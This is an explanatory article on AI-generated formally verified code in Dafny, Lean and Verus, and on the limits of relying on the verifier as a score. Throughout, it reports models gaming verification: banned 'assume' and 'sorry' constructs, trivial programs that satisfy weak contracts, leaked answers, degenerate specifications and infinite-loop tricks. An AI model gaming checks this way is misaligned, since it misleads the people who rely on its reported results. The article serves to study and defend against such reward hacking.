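The judge rejected 12 of Gemini's 43 accepted Dafny programs and half of Codex's Lean programs. Zhao and colleagues found that some rejected programs contained a contradictory `assume` or a `sorry`, which the prompts had banned, and others implemented a simpler algorithm that met the same contract. The paper doesn't give separate counts, so we can't tell how common cheating was, but the results show that banning a construct in the prompt isn't enough. An ordinary program can look for `assume` more reliably than a language model can, so the judge need only decide whether the algorithm is the right one.

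An ordinary Dafny contract also doesn't limit running time, so Dafny can accept a slow program. In Breen, Letson and colleagues' *AxDafny* (2026), an agent wrote Dafny solutions to competitive programming problems, and Dafny accepted 52 of 100 solutions of medium difficulty. Only 6 of the 52 passed the original tests after being compiled to Python, while 44 exceeded the time limit and 2 ran out of memory. Translation to Python may account for some of the slowness.

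Success rates are much lower when a model must also write the specification. On 687 problems from VeriContest, a benchmark of verified Rust programs, GPT-5.5 scored 5.51%, the best earlier result that Vempaty and colleagues cite. Their own system scored 7.79%, though with more attempts per problem. Tan (2026) used Dafny's verdict as a training reward in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, and the models learned to exploit weak specifications.

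Most of these tasks are also short. Solutions in the vericoding benchmark usually need fewer than 100 lines, whereas Microsoft's *About the Leaderboard* describes 849 Verus tasks that average about 950 lines each and come from eight real projects, including operating systems and storage systems.

### Trust in the solver and the translator

An incorrect program can pass even with a good contract and no hidden assumptions, because the trusted base includes the translator and the whole solver. A bug in the translator could omit a condition or add a false assumption, and Z3 would then give a correct answer about the wrong formula.

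Zhao and colleagues point to Z3's history of bugs and cite two studies from 2020 that used fuzzing, which means testing a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing a solver is difficult because the tester must know the right answer for each new formula. Winterer and colleagues combined two formulas that both had solutions, or both had none, in a way that guaranteed the same answer for the combination. Mansur and colleagues altered existing formulas to produce new tests with known answers. Both studies found serious bugs in widely used solvers. Those bugs are old, but solvers are large and still changing, so similar ones may remain.

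The compiler also matters if someone runs the program. In Vempaty and colleagues' largest experiment, 209 of the 9,731 programs that Dafny accepted failed when translated to Python. Those failures were visible. A compiler bug that silently changed a result would be worse, and verifying the Dafny source wouldn't reveal it.

#### Certificates for a small checker

A solver can reduce the need for trust by writing a certificate that explains its answer. Take the query for the end of the loop in `Double`. If r ≠ 2n, then r is either larger or smaller than 2n. For the larger case, the certificate could tell a checker to double i ≤ n and combine the result with r = 2i:

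r = 2i ≤ 2n < r

This implies r < r, which is impossible. The smaller case uses i ≥ n in the same way. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare, so it can be far smaller than the solver. Lean's `bv_decide` relies on such certificates.

The formulas that Dafny and Verus usually produce are harder to certify fully and quickly. The certificate has to record which positions the solver tried in every claim about a whole list, and it has to justify each kind of reasoning the solver used. The solver cvc5 can produce certificates, but some of the steps may lack enough detail for a checker to follow. Writing and checking a certificate also takes extra time, and its size depends on how much work the solver did. A scorer could limit this overhead by requesting certificates only for programs that pass, but Dafny and Verus don't check certificates in normal use.

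A certificate also doesn't show whether the formula represents the program correctly. The system in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* translates Rust programs into Lean theorems and relies on Lean's kernel instead of the solver, but its users still have to trust the translation.

### Compared with Lean and Rocq

Lean and Rocq need a much smaller trusted base than Dafny and Verus, but the user has to supply more of the proof. In `Double`, the invariants were enough for Z3 to complete the proof. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini's errors in Dafny soon became mostly logical ones, which the model could work on, while in Verus it kept making syntax and type errors and in Lean it often cited lemmas that didn't exist. Yao's results suggest that search tools can prevent many of these false citations on easier tasks.

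The ranking of the tools isn't fixed either. Codex produced more accepted programs in Lean than in Verus, but the two were equal after the judge's rejections. Dafny remained ahead for both models.

Lean and Rocq can time out too, because some of their tactics search for proofs. An update can also break an old proof script. But once Lean has built a proof term, a kernel can check it again without repeating the search. Dafny has to run the solver each time it checks a program, and a new version of Z3 may fail to find an answer that an older version found. To reproduce a Dafny score, developers need to keep the exact versions of Dafny and Z3, the random seed and the resource limits along with the program.

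## Programs rewarded for meeting weak specifications

A program can pass with a correct solver and no hidden assumptions and still be useless, because its contract may ask for too little. This Dafny contract for sorting a list requires only that the output be in order:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

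An empty list has no elements out of order, so Dafny accepts the method. A second postcondition, `ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)`, closes the gap. A multiset records how often each element occurs, so the output must now contain the same elements as the input, with the same multiplicities. Other additions look reasonable but leave room for wrong programs, as the input [3, 1, 3] shows:

| What the contract requires | A wrong output that it allows |
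|---|---|
| in order | [] |
| in order, same length | [0, 0, 0] |
| in order, same distinct elements | [1, 3] |
| in order, same length and same distinct elements | [1, 1, 3] |
| in order, same multiset | none |

Gaps in a specification are easy to overlook. *SpecRL* (2026), a study of models that write specifications, illustrates Dafny's annotations with a method for finding the largest number in an array of natural numbers. Its postcondition is that the result is at least as large as every element. A program that adds up all the elements also satisfies this, and for 3 and 5 it returns 8. The specification must also require the result to be one of the elements.

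Sometimes the contract is already weak when the model receives it, and sometimes the model writes the contract or weakens it. A model that could edit the sorting contract might delete the multiset clause, or add the precondition `requires |s| == 0` so that the program only has to handle empty lists. A scorer can detect such edits by comparing the contract with the original, but this doesn't help if the original is weak.

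### Training a model on Dafny's verdict

Most of the weak contracts in Tan's experiment came with the tasks. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 618 tasks and tested it on another 265. The tasks were programming problems from the APPS collection, in the Dafny versions made for the vericoding benchmark. Each had an English description, a contract and a method with an empty body, and some also included helper functions.

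The model wrote eight programs for each task, and a scoring program gave each one a reward:

- 1 if it compiled, verified and passed a check for cheating
- 0.1 if it compiled and passed the check for cheating but did not verify
- 0 otherwise

The check for cheating compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals and searched for constructs that skip verification, such as `assume false`. Training used GRPO with some refinements from DAPO, a later variant.

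The mean reward on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps, then fell to 0.539 by the end. The thesis's abstract describes this as a rise in "verified reward" from 2.2% to 58.1%. These figures include the partial rewards for programs that compiled but didn't verify, so they can overstate the share that verified. At the peak, that share was between 53.4%, if all the failed programs compiled, and 58.1%, if none did.

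Training called Dafny about 200,000 times, too many for anyone to read all the programs. Tan instead inspected the model's answers to five of the test tasks, which were logged at every checkpoint. The answers quickly became very short and then hardly changed. Many of the programs that verified consisted of little more than a constant or a call to a function the task supplied.

#### Weak contracts, leaked answers and partial rewards

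The contract for Cowbell Packing, one of the five tasks, required only that the result not be negative. The model's entire program was `result := 0;`. Dafny correctly accepted the program because it meets the contract, but it doesn't solve the problem in the description.

Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm with sides a and b. A helper function computed a × b − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal that function's value. The model's program only called this function. Unlike the Cowbell program, it returns the correct answer, but the task already contained the solution, so passing it is no evidence that the model can write programs.

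Dafny can partly prevent this. If the task's author marks a helper function as `ghost`, contracts can refer to it but the compiled program can't call it. The model could still copy the farm formula into its own code, though. Marking the helper as `ghost` works better when the helper is a slow but obviously correct method, such as trying every possibility, and the task is to find a faster one. Even then, someone has to test the speed separately.

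The partial reward of 0.1 caused a different problem, since the model could earn it with code that compiled but proved nothing. It looks too small to matter next to a reward of 1, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose one of eight programs compiles without verifying and the other seven don't compile. The successful one gets an advantage of

(0.1 − 0.0125) / 0.0331 ≈ 2.65,

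which is exactly what it would have got for a full reward of 1 in the same position. The difference between 0.1 and 1 only matters in groups where at least one program verifies. Early in training few groups did, so the model had a strong incentive to learn templates that compile. This is a sensible first step towards writing Dafny, but it can raise the mean reward without any progress on proofs.

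Five tasks are too few to show how much of the increase came from such shortcuts. Tan also defines a "hack rate", the share of verified programs that altered the contract or used a forbidden construct. The Cowbell program did neither, so it would count as a strict success.

#### Filtering the tasks

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 on how faithfully the contract expressed the description, how much of the solution it leaked and how difficult the task was. A filter based on these ratings kept 1,149 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for testing. It kept 29% of the APPS tasks and 58% of the others, which suggests that APPS, the source used in the first experiment, was particularly poor. However, the filter also removed faithful tasks that were too easy, so not all the APPS tasks it removed were defective.

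| Tasks and attempts | Model | Measure | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original, one attempt | Qwen2.5-7B | mean reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| filtered, one attempt | Qwen2.5-7B | mean reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| filtered, up to four attempts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | share of tasks solved | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

Removing the easy passes made each reward more meaningful, but it left the 7B model with far fewer rewards to learn from. On the filtered tasks, the untrained model's mean reward of 0.003 implies that at most 0.3% of its programs verified. If p is the chance that one program verifies, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is at most about 2% on the filtered tasks and 16% on the original ones.

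In the last experiment, a larger model could revise its program up to three times after seeing Dafny's error messages. Trying to change the contract now carried a penalty of 0.5. The abstract reports that the verified pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the two figures come from different models with different numbers of attempts. The 9.7% is also a mean reward that includes partial credit, so the 7B model could in principle have scored almost that much without producing a single verified program. A fairer baseline is the larger model before training, which solved 5.4%.

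The model mainly learned to write better first drafts, and the error messages led to few repairs. Of the 90 logged test episodes that ended in a verified program, 87 had succeeded at the first attempt. In the training logs, more than half of the episodes that began with a failure later produced empty or nearly empty answers.

### Keeping the contract out of reach

Tan's first check compared only the contract's clauses, so, as described, it could miss a program that left the clauses alone but redefined a helper function they use. The later experiments avoided this by inserting the model's code into marked gaps in the original file, as the vericoding benchmark does.

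In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extract the whole specification from each submission and require it to match the original exactly. They also check for assumptions, axioms and directives that exclude code from verification. A submission that fails either check is penalized even if Dafny verifies it, and the penalty is large enough that cheating scores worse than an honest failure.

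Their example is a method that searches an array for a number. It should return the number's first position, or the array's length if the number isn't there. The contract has three clauses, and neither of two trivial programs meets them all:

| Postcondition | Does "return 0" always meet it? | Does "return the length" always meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The result is between 0 and the array's length | yes | yes |
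| If the result is less than the length, the number is at that position | no | yes |
| The number doesn't occur before that position | yes | no |

The reward starts with the weighted share of proof obligations that the program meets, called Ω. It adds 2 for a complete proof, subtracts 1 for a changed specification and subtracts 3 for an assumption in place of a proof. If the three postconditions were the only obligations, the scores would be:

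| Submission | Ω | Adjustment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct program with a complete proof | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| "return 0", contract unchanged | 0.67 | none | 0.67 |
| "return 0", second postcondition deleted | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "return 0", second postcondition assumed | 1 | −3 | −2 |

A model that never submits anything gets −1.5, which is less than it would get for an honest attempt but more than for assuming the result.

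The number of obligations in each category comes from the original task, so a model can't raise its share by adding trivial obligations, such as the loop invariant `true`. For tasks where the model only writes annotations, Ma and colleagues also take the annotations from a reference proof, hide them from the model and test whether the model's annotations are strong enough to prove them. This detects weak invariants that Dafny would accept.

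A Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters was trained to write both code and proofs for DafnyBench's contracts. Training with detailed partial credit raised the share of unseen tasks it solved from 66.1% to 93.5%, while a reward of 1 for a sound proof and 0 otherwise raised it only to 71.0%. Both rewards included the checks for cheating, so the difference comes from the partial credit. These figures count only programs that verify completely with the specification intact, so partial credit can't inflate them as it did Tan's results.

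The trained model also improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on a set of Verus tasks, although its training included no Verus or Rust, so it learned more than the quirks of DafnyBench's contracts. But a fixed contract can still be too weak. The Cowbell program would have passed all of these checks and earned the full score of 3.

In an experiment on reported issues in Python projects, a model had to write both a small verified program with the required behaviour and a patch for the project. In the best training results, 88.1% of the small programs passed verification, but only 72.5% of the patches passed the projects' own tests. The verifier did not check the patches, so these figures don't measure how often the specifications were weak. But scoring by the verifier alone would have overestimated how many issues the model fixed.

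### Testing a contract with wrong answers

A developer can test a contract before training by checking whether it accepts programs that are obviously wrong. The simplest of these return 0, an empty list or the unchanged input. They have no loops, so Dafny needs no invariants from the model and usually gives a clear answer. This test would have shown within seconds that the Cowbell contract was too weak. The array search contract passes because each trivial program violates one of its clauses.

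Developers can find subtler gaps by mutating programs. They take a correct program, change it slightly and check whether it still meets the contract. For example, a sorting program that drops duplicates will meet a contract that compares only the distinct elements, which reveals the gap. A rejection is harder to interpret, because the mutated program might meet the contract but need different invariants to prove it. Some mutations leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so meeting the contract doesn't reveal a gap in those cases.

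Checking a contract against individual inputs and outputs avoids both problems. For the input [3, 1, 3], a good sorting contract accepts [1, 3, 3] and rejects every other list. A contract that rejects the correct output is wrong or too strict, and one that accepts a wrong output is too weak. The check involves no program or loop invariant, so it is often a short calculation. *SpecRL* uses a test-based measure of completeness as a reward for models that write Dafny specifications. For the paper's method that finds the largest number, testing the wrong output 8 for the inputs 3 and 5 would reveal the missing clause.

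Examples cover only some inputs, but they are needed only to test the contract. The proof then shows that the program meets the contract on every input. A contract that gives the right answer on a few varied examples could still be wrong on other inputs, but it is unlikely to be as empty as the one for Cowbell Packing.

The examples can also be wrong. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for coding tasks whose tests contradict the description. One agent reads the description and the code and writes a Lean function that computes the intended result. It doesn't see the tests, because it might copy their mistakes. Another agent translates the tests into Lean. If the function and the translated tests disagree, Lean's kernel can certify the conflict.

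With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system certified 51.1% of the conflicts in tasks with deliberately corrupted tests. It declared 8.1% of these tasks free of conflict, compared with 39.8% for a language model acting as a judge. Most of this difference arises because the system can abstain, which it did in 34.9% of cases. The remaining cases suggest that it detected about 57% of the conflicts, slightly fewer than the judge's 60%. It also raised more false alarms on sound tasks (6.0% against 2.3%). Its main benefit is that people can check its evidence. They audited 60 certificates and found 52 faithful to the task.

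A Lean function of this kind determines the output, whereas a weak postcondition may not. But the function is also a complete solution, so a developer who turned it into a training task would have to hide it from the model or accept that the model could see the answer.

### Critics and reference contracts

Models that write their own specifications need a different defence, because there is no original specification to compare against. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a model to write Dafny specifications for existing programs and rewarded it when Dafny could verify them. The model learned to write weak specifications that were trivially true of the program.

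The remedy was to compare each specification with a trusted one. Let P and Q be the trusted precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the model's. In outline, the model's contract is strong enough if

P implies P′, and P and Q′ together imply Q.

To earn the reward, a generated contract must allow every input that the trusted reference contract allows and guarantee at least as much about the output. If the reference for sorting requires the output to be in order and to contain the same elements as the input, including duplicates, a contract that requires only order earns no reward. This comparison covers all inputs, but it requires a reference contract for every training task, and if a reference is too weak, equally weak contracts also earn the reward.

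A critic model can work without a reference. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck's *AlphaVerus* (2024), built on Llama 3.1 70B, is an early example. It translated Dafny programs into Verus over several rounds, using successful translations as examples in later rounds. Critique models checked whether each translation still matched the original. With these models, the system translated about 45% of DafnyBench.

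Without the critique models, faulty translations got into the examples and led to more faulty ones. Blocking one trick led the system to others, including trivial specifications and rarely used debugging statements that allow infinite loops. A method that never returns can satisfy any postcondition because it never produces a result to check. Expert iteration could have spread DeepSeek's false proofs in the same way that the examples spread faulty translations.

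Critics can also catch leaked answers, which test programs and examples can't find because a contract that leaks its answer may still be strong. Tan's filter used a critic this way. Using a critic to filter the tasks once before training is safer than using its judgments as a reward, because the model can't learn what the critic accepts. But a critic can miss a weak contract, as the judge's misses in Biyani and Dvijotham's test suggest, so it makes sense to run trivial programs and known wrong outputs against the contract as well.

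### A verified compression library

Software outside a benchmark rarely comes with a complete contract. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura described an experiment by Kim Morrison in which Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The result was lean-zip, which Gopinathan later tested. It passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it with little human guidance.

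The main theorem, that decompression restores the original data, covers every compression level but only data under a gigabyte. De Moura attributed the size limit to the way Claude built the proof. In June, Lean (2026) presented a later version that lets the caller choose the limit.

The theorem would also hold for a library that returned its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing. Such a library wouldn't compress anything, and other programs couldn't read its output, but zlib's tests rule it out. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, so it doesn't specify what should happen with a damaged or hostile file.

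De Moura wrote in the same essay that "a proof cannot be gamed", whereas an AI system can pass tests by hard-coding the expected values. Tan's experiment shows that whether a proof can be gamed depends on the specification. The Cowbell program has a valid proof for every input, but it is as useless as a program with hard-coded answers. De Moura does expect writing specifications to become the central task of engineering, and he suggests using a simple, obviously correct program as the specification for a faster one.

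Gopinathan ran his test in April 2026. In his kirancodes post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, he says he first removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent wouldn't assume the code was correct and give up. The agent ran 16 programs in parallel for about 19 hours, feeding generated files to different parts of the library.

One of the two bugs it found was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had stated or proved any theorem. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the recorded size with the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes could therefore make the program run out of memory. The usual `unzip` program checks the recorded size first. A suitable specification could have required the same check, but the theorem about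 compression and decompression does not cover archive sizes.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the calculation of its total size overflowed, and the runtime reserved far too little space. Reading a file into that space could then overwrite other data. The Lean Language Reference lists the fix in Lean 4.29.1 and in an update to the older 4.28 series, both released on 14 April. Such a request now produces an out-of-memory error, which protects other data, but lean-zip still needs its own check to handle the hostile archive properly.

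Critics objected to the post's title because neither bug was in the compression and decompression code that Lean had proved correct. Fixing the runtime required no change to the theorems about that code. Gopinathan acknowledges in the post that both bugs were outside what the proofs covered, and calls the absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code the remarkable result. He compares it with an earlier study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which random testing found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

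The theorem is better evidence than the test that the decompressed data is always correct. The agent's tools mainly detect crashes and memory errors, which Lean's type system largely prevents even in code without a correctness proof. Defenders of the title replied that users run the whole program, including the runtime and the archive reader, and that a crash in any part of it is a bug to them.
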